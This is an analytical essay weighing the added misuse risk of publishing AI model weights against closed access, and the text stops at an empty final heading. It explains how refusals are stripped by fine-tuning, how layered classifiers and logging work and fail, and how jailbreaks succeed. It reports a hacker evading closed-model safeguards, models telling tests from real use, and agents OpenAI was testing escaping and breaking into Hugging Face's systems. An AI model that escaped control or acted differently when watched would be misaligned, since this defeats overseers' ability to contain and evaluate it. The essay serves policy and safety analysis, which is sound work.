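# The added risk of publishing a model's weights instead of keeping the same model behind closed access

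## What published weights allow that closed access does not

An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface (API) that its developer controls. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study a model's internal workings, and it lets a hospital use the model without sending patient records to another company. It also gives the model to people who want to commit fraud or break into computers. AI companies, academics and governments disagree about how much publishing a model's weights adds to the harm the same model would do if it stayed closed.

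A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training gradually adjusts them, using enormous quantities of text or images, until the outputs become useful. Whatever the model has learned about French grammar or computer security is spread across billions of these numbers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that some 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files and the code to run them has the model, without repeating the training.

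Companies often call publishing a model's weights "open source", which overstates what they release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that most developers keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. This is a loss for science, but it hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run a model and change its behaviour.

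Access to a model comes in degrees, which people have classified in several ways. *How Does Access Impact Risk* (Brammer, 2023), an early attempt that relied heavily on a working group's judgement, used seven levels and concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access increases. The most important step is making the weights downloadable. Before that step, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a developer can still update its filters, cut off a user, watch how people use the model or shut it down, but afterwards it can do none of these. There is little middle ground. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers, case by case. The weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests (Brammer, 2023), and from then on LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, despite Meta's terms of access.

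### The path of a request

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the defences a hypothetical developer uses when someone asks its closed model for help with something the developer wants to prevent. They chose these defences because they expected leading companies to use similar ones.

The person needs an account, and the developer checks identities to stop banned users from opening new ones. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests, then blocks harmful requests and logs each block. The remaining requests reach the main model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests itself (refusal training). If the main model answers anyway, another classifier reads the request and answer together and can hold back the answer. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning,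 then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reads the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (inputs that get a safeguarded model to give help it is meant to refuse) and retrains the model and classifiers on these findings, every 24 hours in this example.

Not every real service has all of these layers, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safeguards differ widely. They also distinguish safeguards that training builds into the weights from safeguards that the developer places around the model. The identity check, both classifiers, the log, the reviewer, the ban and the daily repair are all of the second kind. They sit on the developer's computers, and none of them is in the downloaded file. A developer can publish a classifier next to its weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*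 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial for the user to disable. Similarly, a closed service can put a hidden watermark on every image it produces, but someone running the model at home can leave that step out.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training and any gaps in knowledge that the developer created by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Users can undo refusal training by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data, and most evidence suggests they can do so cheaply. Gaps in knowledge seem to last longer. The licence also comes with the weights, but users may not obey it. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes.

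Use of a downloaded model can sometimes still be monitored. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places where the model can run: on the user's own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, or with a hosting provider that runs open-weight models for its customers, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. By default, the original developer sees none of this use. But a hosting provider knows which model each customer is running, and it can log and filter requests much as the developer of a closed model would.

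This intermediate case matters because the biggest open models are hard to run at home. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models in early 2025, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer. (Solaiman works at Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, which has a commercial interest in their spread.) A hosting provider is therefore often the convenient choice for a large model, and its logs and filters will catch some people who never thought about them. Anyone who has thought about them can avoid them by renting bare machines by the hour and running the model there. Running a model on hardware you own or rent in this way is called self-hosting.

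### Five powers that come with the file

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customizability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use. They meant the list to explain the benefits of openness as well as the risks. Harm is easier to measure when the differences are grouped by what a malicious user can do with the weights. This grouping gives five powers, which do not correspond one to one with the five properties.

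Customizability covers two of the things that published weights allow: removing refusals and training in new skills. Removing refusals gives someone, at most, the capabilities the model already had, while training it further on a collection of malicious code, or on photographs of a particular woman, produces a model that its developer never built or tested. Kapoor and colleagues report that people had already fine-tuned open image models to make sexual pictures of specific individuals, and that others with no expertise could then use those versions.

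Someone who misuses a published model on his own machine has no provider monitoring or reporting him. Under closed access, the provider logs each failed attempt and closes his account after enough of them. On his own machine, he can try a thousand variations and pay only for electricity. He can also rehearse there for an attack on a closed service, since flaws in an open model sometimes carry over to similar closed ones, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues raise.

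Running a model locally also removes the provider's limits on volume, though Kapoor's list does not include this as a separate item. A closed service can cap the number of requests per account and charges for each one. Solaiman and colleagues note that a self-hosted model has no such cap. It can produce as much text as the hardware allows, so the limit depends on how much hardware the user can pay for.

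A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, which Kapoor calls the "inability to rescind". Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Repositories such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters many casual users but does not remove copies from private disks.

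Because published weights cannot be recalled, one person's work on them can also serve everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users up to teams with a developer's resources, and observe that these groups do not act separately. A skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to find that copy. (Some of these authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they would have an interest in playing such dangers down.) Estimates of how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard are therefore easy to misread, because only the first to remove it has to make that effort.

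Kapoor's remaining property, broader access, concerns how many people have these powers. Anyone can download the model, but probably not everyone can afford the hardware to use it well, such as eight H100s.

In practice, a person can have some of these powers without the others. Some closed developers sell a fine-tuning service, which trains the model on a customer's data without handing over the weights. The customer can teach the model new skills but has no permanent copy, and the developer can watch what the customer does. A hosting provider's customer may have a model without refusals but no privacy. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has all five powers, but the rest of the public has none of them unless the thief shares the files.

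### Putting the difference into numbers

The added risk of publishing a model's weights is the expected harm with the weights published minus the expected harm from the same model under closed access. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Nobody can observe both quantities for one model over the same period, but developers do choose between publishing the weights and keeping access closed. According to Tse and colleagues, the maker of GLM-5.3 first let vetted security partners test the model, later widened access and opened an API, and only then published the weights. It could have stopped at any point before publishing them.

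For a single kind of harm, a simple product gives the expected amount in a year:

expected harm = people who try × chance of useful help × chance of not being stopped × amount of use × damage per use

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter formula, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. The longer form is more useful here because publishing weights affects the factors differently.

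Removing a model's refusals raises the chance of useful help, and training the model in new skills can raise it above what the original would offer without safeguards. The chance can also fall slightly if the tampering damages the model. For someone who self-hosts, the chance of not being stopped by the developer or a hosting provider is close to one. The amount of use can also grow, because it is limited by hardware instead of a rate limit.

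Publishing a model's weights leaves the damage from each harmful use roughly the same. A forged invoice costs its victim the same amount whether the model that wrote it was published or closed. Spam filters, bank checks and the screening of DNA orders also work the same way in both cases, because they act after the model has given its answer.

It is harder to say how publishing weights changes the number of people who try to misuse a model. Publication lets in people whom an identity check would have turned away, and it may tempt some who would otherwise have found the effort too great. Clymer and colleagues base their whole risk model on the second effect. They imagine novices with less than $30,000 and limited patience, and they count a safeguard as working when it adds more hours of work than these novices are willing to put in. But the hardware needed to run a large model is too expensive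 for some people who could have afforded a monthly subscription.

Permanence determines how many years to add up, and is not a factor in the product because the product covers one year. A developer can stop a closed model's total from growing by withdrawing the model, or reduce the total by repairing a safeguard. A published model's total keeps growing for as long as anyone still finds the model worth using.

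It helps to try some invented numbers. Hold the number of people, the amount of use and the damage per use fixed. Under closed access, let the chance of useful help be 0.2 and the chance of not being stopped 0.7, which multiply to 0.14. With open weights let them be 0.9 and 1.0, which multiply to 0.90. If 1,000 people each try once, 140 of them get what they want under closed access and 900 do with the weights published. The added risk is 0.76 per attempt. Here are all four combinations:

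| | Developer watches (0.7 not stopped) | Nobody watches (1.0 not stopped) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in place (0.2 get help) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Refusals removed (0.9 get help) | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Removing the refusals while the developer keeps watching raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.63, a gain of 0.49. If the developer stops watching but the refusals stay in place, the figure rises from 0.14 to 0.20, a gain of 0.06. These gains add up to 0.55, but making both changes raises the figure by 0.76. The remaining 0.21 arises only when both changes happen together, and is the product of the two increases, 0.7 and 0.3.

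This is because escaping notice is worth much more to someone the model nearly always helps than to someone it refuses four times out of five. What monitoring contributes therefore depends on whether the refusals hold. In this example, it prevents 0.06 when they do and 0.27 when they do not. Experiments that test one safeguard at a time, with the others intact, will miss this overlap, and adding up their results will understate the effect of publishing the weights. The bottom-left cell also roughly describes a real situation, in which a hosting provider runs a model stripped of its refusals but monitors its customers as closely as a closed developer would.

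The risk under closed access deserves as much attention as the risk under open weights, because the added risk is the difference between them. If the open product stays at 0.90 but the closed safeguards are poor, so that 0.8 of attempts get help and 0.95 go unstopped, the closed product is 0.76 and openness adds only 0.14. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, and ask analysts to examine how good its defences are. Evidence that closed models are easy to jailbreak raises the estimated overall risk but lowers the estimated risk that openness adds.

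A weakness of the formula is that each factor is an average over very different users. A teenager and a state intelligence service do not have the same chance of passing an identity check, and the users who pass most easily may also do the most damage per use. Multiplying averages hides this. The remedy is to multiply the factors separately for each type of user and then add the results.

Anterola and colleagues make one of the few attempts to quantify how much openness adds to the risk of cyberattacks, using five classes of attacker. For each form of release, they calculate exposure by multiplying actor access, capability retention, throughput and detection failure, then adding a term for leakage such as stolen weights. They set exposure at 1.0 for ordinary public API access and 2.0 for open weights. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate that AI would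 enable an extra $67.9 billion of cybercrime a year through a public API and $135.8 billion with open weights. They say that the release values are their own uncited priors and that nobody has measured them. The 2.0 also looks like a placeholder because it is the same for every class of attacker, from petty fraudster to state.

Their table is still useful because it compares open weights with more than one kind of closed access. By its estimates, open weights cause twice the harm of the public API, about three and a half times the harm of an API with safety filters ($39.3 billion), and over 400 times the harm of trusted access, where the developer serves only customers it has vetted ($0.32 billion). None of these figures is very reliable, but the large differences between them would remain under almost any plausible change in the inputs. A claim about what openness adds therefore needs to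 specify which closed service is the comparison.

### Three baselines

Much of the literature uses the term "marginal risk", which covers more than one comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on the subject, summarises a policy brief that advised people to consider the marginal risk of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". These comparisons have different answers, and only the first, narrowed to the same model under closed access, gives the added risk of openness. The usual pre-existing technology is web search. As more models have been released, it has also become common to compare a model with other open models that people can already download.

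The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights can vary widely with the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a group of fraudsters would succeed 100 times a year with web search alone, 130 times with a new model behind closed access, 170 times with an older open model, and 180 times with the new model's published weights. Publishing the weights then adds 80 frauds a year relative to web search, 50 relative to closed access, and 10 relative to the older open model. An analyst could correctly report any of these figures as the release's marginal risk.

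Publishing a model's weights can add no more risk than the difference in harm between the open model and web search alone, as long as the closed version would not reduce harm below the web search level. If an open model gives a would-be poisoner nothing he could not find online, publishing it adds nothing to the risk of poisoning. But a model can help a wrongdoer far more than web search does and still carry almost no added risk from openness, if the closed version would have helped him just as much. Studies that give one group a chatbot and another a search engine are therefore evidence about AI in general, and are evidence about openness only when they find little or no effect.

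Comparing a model with other open models shows a developer what publishing it would change, given what is already available. Tse and colleagues reason that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily. That seems right for any one release. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even when each looked acceptable at the time. In the example, the older open model added 70 frauds relative to web search, and the new one appears to add only 10 because the older one had already been published.

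## The case that publishing weights adds a large and permanent risk

People who think openness adds a great deal of risk usually compare a published model with the same model behind its developer's service. They worry most about models that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some models can already give real help with serious harm, and later models will give more.
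2. While such a model is closed, its developer can block much of that help, see who is asking for it and repair safeguards that fail.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can escape these controls.
4. Nobody can take the weights back, and nobody can know before release everything that people will manage to do with them.

Critics of openness conclude that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities adds a large and lasting risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publication of such models "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The critics' conclusion does not cover weaker models, which they tend to welcome.

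### Who makes the case

The most prominent advocates of this view sell closed models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and impossible to withdraw them. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it would gain if governments came to distrust the free models that compete with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that these warnings could lead to regulatory capture, where safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Lawfare relayed an anonymous source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban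 every three to five months.

Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield US companies from competition but do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests should settle whether open models are riskier. OpenAI's interests are more mixed, since it also publishes open models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed a letter against restrictions on open weights, and that Anthropic did not.

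Many who share the worry have no closed model to sell. UK AISI shares it even though it needs open weights for some of its own research. Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it is hard to overstate how much openness helps safety research, then listed the same dangers as Amodei. Adam Hadley wrote *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), on terrorists' use of AI, as head of Tech Against Terrorism, though he also runs an AI company, QuantSpark AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the worry most bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2*, under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He admits that models had to become more capable than he expected before this mattered.

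The most telling support comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the open-weight developer Z.AI and so have an interest in publishing weights. They accept that publication cannot be reversed, and that a capability can be tolerable behind a closed service but too dangerous to publish.

### The argument from irreversibility

A developer cannot take back published weights, so it has to judge how dangerous the model is before publishing them. The argument from irreversibility is about what happens when the developer judges wrongly.

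Suppose the tests before release miss a weakness that lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month. A closed developer notices after two months and repairs it, so the mistake costs $2 million. With the weights published, the damage goes on for as long as criminals find the model useful. If that is two years, the mistake costs $24 million. In general:

extra cost of an error = damage per month × (months the model stays useful − months a closed developer needs to repair it)

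If one assessment in twenty contains an error like this, publishing adds $1.1 million of expected damage per release. These figures are invented, but they show that irreversibility adds risk even if the open and closed versions are equally well protected on the first day.

There are good reasons to expect errors in assessments of a model. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. People also keep finding ways to make an existing model more capable, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools, so an accurate assessment may be out of date within a year.

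The developer is also the only one who judges whether a model is safe to publish. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for more testing. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that publishing would not create substantially more danger than existing models did. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The paper calls each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

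Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that closed developers can assess the system they intend to run, with its refusals and monitoring in place. They argue that open developers should assess the most dangerous system a well-funded group could make from the weights, and should stop at a lower level of capability than closed developers.

The argument depends on closed developers noticing and correcting their mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and on closed models' weights staying secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but it warns that some companies' security may not stop a sophisticated attacker.

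Critics mostly dispute a different assumption, that withholding one model keeps its abilities from criminals for long. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls trying to do so "an unwinnable battle", because open models keep catching up. UK AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. If an equally capable open model would have appeared after seven months anyway, the extra cost of the error in the example falls from $22 million to $5 million, even though the release is still permanent.

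This objection seems to me too quick if it is meant to dismiss the argument altogether.

Someone could also have withheld the later open model, and UK AISI regards the months in between as time for defenders to prepare. Those months help a lot in computer security, where a company can often repair a flaw in days, but they may help little in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The inability to recall published weights therefore matters most in fields where defences take a long time to develop and distribute.

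### The argument from exposure

A closed service that fails to block an attacker can still protect people, because it keeps a record of what the attacker did. The security researcher Joshua Saxe based an argument on this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), written soon after Z.AI published GLM-5.2 that June.

Until then, Saxe argues, an attacker might manage to keep opening fake accounts with a leading model's provider and persuade the model to help him hack. But the provider logged his requests, so if anyone discovered the attack later, defenders could learn his methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for about nine months. GLM-5.2 was the first open model that people widely considered good enough for such tasks, and an attacker could run it privately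 on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

If Saxe is right, publishing weights increases the number of people who attempt attacks, as well as their chance of success. A calculation that holds the number of attackers fixed leaves out the first effect. That effect is probably strongest for skilled groups, whose methods take a long time to develop and lose value once defenders know them.

Saxe also expects criminals to start selling access to open models, so their customers wouldn't have to buy hardware. Those customers would have less privacy than people who run a model on their own machines, because they would have to trust the seller, rather than Anthropic, with logs of their use. Police also seize criminal services. Uren describes an international operation that took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one malware network, and cites the security company Proofpoint's view that such raids spread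 distrust among criminals.

The argument assumes that attackers knew about the logs, feared them and had no good private alternative. Saxe infers the fear from attacks that did not happen, but attackers may have been slow to take up new tools. Providers have caught some people using closed models for attacks, so logs can expose attackers, but they did not deter those people. The evidence of demand for a private alternative is more direct. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

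Uren's main example counts against the assumption that fear of exposure deters attackers. A young man in Addis Ababa used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He was so careless that he edited his CV, with his full name on it, on a hacked server he was using to launch attacks, so an AI company's logs were unlikely to frighten him. But careless attackers are the ones investigators find, and a careful attacker who avoided closed models leaves no case to report. The example therefore shows that the risk of exposure does not deter everyone, but it is weak evidence about how many people it does deter.

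Others doubt that removing the deterrent does much damage. Nathan Lambert had claimed that publishing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would speed up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 reached that level and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert revisited his claim and largely stood by it, but wrote that he was nervous about it.

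Saxe does not want to restrict open models. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he warned against overregulating technology with both good and bad uses, and he proposes responding to GLM-5.2 by getting the best AI to defenders quickly. Someone can therefore accept that open models add a large risk to cybersecurity and still oppose restricting them.

### The argument from the weakest layer

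Training a model to refuse harmful requests has never worked reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a contest in which people submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train against the attacks they know about, and people find new ones. So companies also use other defences, such as classifiers and account bans, and several added safeguards when they could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons.

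The argument from the weakest layer is that these outer defences provide most of the protection in the most dangerous domains, so a downloaded model keeps only its weaker safeguards. Casper and colleagues add that none of a closed developer's usual measures, including safety training, can be relied on once the weights are public.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the classifier that screens requests misses 10% of harmful ones, the model answers 40% of those it receives, and the classifier that screens answers misses 25% of the harmful answers. If the layers fail independently, 1% of harmful requests succeed (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25). Without the two classifiers, 40% succeed. If someone also removes the model's refusals, nearly all succeed.

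Losing safeguards may also add more risk as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the leading open models' hacking skills. Filtering the training data is the main technical method that might reduce this risk.

The 1% figure depends on the layers failing independently. If a request that gets past one layer usually gets past the others, because it looks innocent, the closed service might let through nearly 10%. Publishing the weights would then multiply successful requests by about ten instead of a hundred.

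The safeguards around a closed model also have to work in practice. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two closed models that the hacker in Addis Ababa used flagged a total of ten policy violations, and he got around all of them. Uren, who does not conclude that safeguards are useless, thinks the problem is that criminal hacking looks the same as legitimate security testing unless one knows the user's intent. If he is right, closed models' safeguards provide less protection in cybersecurity, so publishing the weights removes less. Safeguards may work better in biology, where fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions.

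*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers, disputes the assumption that the developer's defences matter most. Banks can block payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Since these defences apply equally to open and closed models, they reduce the added risk of open release but don't remove it. For instance, if screening DNA orders stopped nine in ten attempts to make a virus, it would also cut the added risk to a tenth. The remaining risk would depend on how many people tried and how much harm one success could do.

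## The case that publishing weights adds little risk

People who think publication adds little risk mostly accept that AI can help criminals, but they doubt that keeping the weights private prevents much of that help. They give four reasons, often without distinguishing them, though each needs its own evidence: determined people get past a closed model's safeguards anyway, comparable open models already exist, lack of access to a model is seldom an attacker's main obstacle, and defenders get the model too.

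The method behind this view comes from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They asked anyone who calls open models dangerous to name the threat and the attackers, describe the risks and defences that would exist without open models, show what risk open models add, judge how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state their assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. This result shows gaps in the evidence, but they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Most of the researchers were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with an interest in open models.

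By July 2026 the view had become an industry position. Microsoft led the work on the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Anthropic did not sign. By early August 235 companies had signed it, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Many signatories would gain from the spread of open models, including Nvidia, which sells the processors that run them. Google and OpenAI signed within days although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

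### Getting past closed safeguards

The signatories write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". In its strongest form, the argument is that a closed model's safeguards only delay a serious attacker, who then gets the same help as someone with the weights. In cybersecurity he may not even need a jailbreak, because his requests can pass for legitimate security testing, as Kapoor and colleagues also warned.

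Publishing the weights adds almost no risk only if nearly everyone who might misuse the model would succeed about as often under closed access. Suppose 100 skilled attackers and 900 unskilled ones each try once. The skilled attackers succeed 95% of the time whether the model is open or closed. The unskilled ones succeed 20% of the time against the closed model and 95% of the time with the weights. Publication then more than triples the total number of successes, from 275 to 950, even though it makes no difference to the skilled attackers.

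But publication may add little to the total damage if skilled attackers cause nearly all of it. If each of their successes costs $1 million and each unskilled success costs $10,000, publication raises the total from $96.8 million to $103.6 million, or about 7%. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that only experts can cause on a large scale, and weakest where AI lets beginners do serious damage.

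Some evidence suggests that beginners get different results from open and closed models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, and a test of simple attacks is weak evidence about what a patient expert could do.

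Some supporters of open models also concede that closed access reduces some risks. Ben Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, the publisher of the image model Stable Diffusion, made the case for open models in AI Frontiers in August 2025. He accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls measurably lower several kinds of risk. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, calls for more open releases but thinks monitoring keeps attackers from relying heavily on closed models. If he is right, attackers can get more help from an open model than from the same model behind closed access.

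### Comparable open models

If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one doesn't reduce what they can do. Uren sees similar reasoning behind a June 2026 warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He thinks the agencies told organisations to prepare because they no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

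This argument compares a new model with other open models instead of with the same model under closed access. In the fraud example, the new release looked nearly harmless only because someone had already published the older model. To show that openness itself adds little risk, a supporter would have to use one of the other arguments to show that the older model was hardly more dangerous open than closed.

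Even for a single release, the argument that a similar model is already public works only if that model is comparable at the dangerous task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, tied at 60 points on a general index of ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, by Z.ai's own figures. So when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, criminals could not already download a model as good at this, and Z.ai could not use the argument, though later developers can use it by citing GLM-5.3.

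### The other steps of an attack

A would-be poisoner or hacker has to do many things that a chatbot cannot do for him. Kapoor and colleagues noted that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the internet could too, and that getting the information might not be the main obstacle. Brooks concluded in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages.

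The writer Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events, the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero. He adds that most of the familiar agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale.

Anyone arguing that publishing a model's weights adds little risk has to show that the model barely helps with the steps of an attack that it can help with. Showing that other steps are hard is not enough, particularly where one success could kill thousands of people. Suppose an attack needs information, which an attacker finds 10% of the time without the model and 90% of the time with it, and then laboratory work, which succeeds 1% of the time. The model raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.9%. The difficulty of the laboratory work keeps both figures low, but the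 model still makes success nine times as likely. If the attacker could have found the information 85% of the time through web search, the model would raise the chance only from 0.85% to 0.9%, and publishing its weights could add no more than that.

The claim also has to stay true as models improve. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years. One of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on their own, so their judgment needs rechecking. Kapoor and colleagues had already used the same method to find that open models added considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of real people.

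Alexander expects some warning before a biological disaster. He reasons that AI will double the effectiveness of biological attacks before it multiplies it a thousandfold, and that governments will react to the first deaths. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts one between those two points. Even if governments reacted, a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but wouldn't remove existing copies.

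### Help for defenders

The signatories of the July letter argue that once attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect and respond to attacks. Z.ai gave this as its reason for releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving those tools to a few closed providers. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work. Z.ai also sells subscriptions to GLM-5.3, so wider use of the model helps its business.

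Z.ai treated publication as carrying some risk. It held the weights back for about two weeks for security checks, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, added request screening, and said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Critics expected these safeguards to weaken once the weights were published.

Supporters' favourite example comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first turned to a leading commercial model for help, but the model's guardrails hindered it, according to the think tank CEPA. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, which worked. In his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng called this a clear example of open models making defence easier.

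There are also general reasons to expect defenders to benefit. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more processors, and can check their own software before releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to the systems under attack, though their estimate assumes that defenders invest in and use the new tools.

But most of these benefits come from having capable AI, which closed models can also provide. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Only the defence that would not have happened under closed access can offset the added risk. Suppose publication lets criminals do an extra $10 million of damage and defenders use the weights to prevent $9 million. If they could have prevented $8 million of that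 through a closed service, publication prevents only $1 million more, so it adds a net $9 million of harm.

So a supporter has to show that many defenders would otherwise have no comparable model, and that they use the open one fast enough to prevent about as much damage as attackers cause with it. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a closed model's guardrails can block a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a closed developer could avoid this problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the guardrails for them. Z.ai's point about small teams is harder to answer, since vetting programmes tend to start with large organisations. Saxe himself wants leading cyber abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

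### Lambert's claim about an open Mythos

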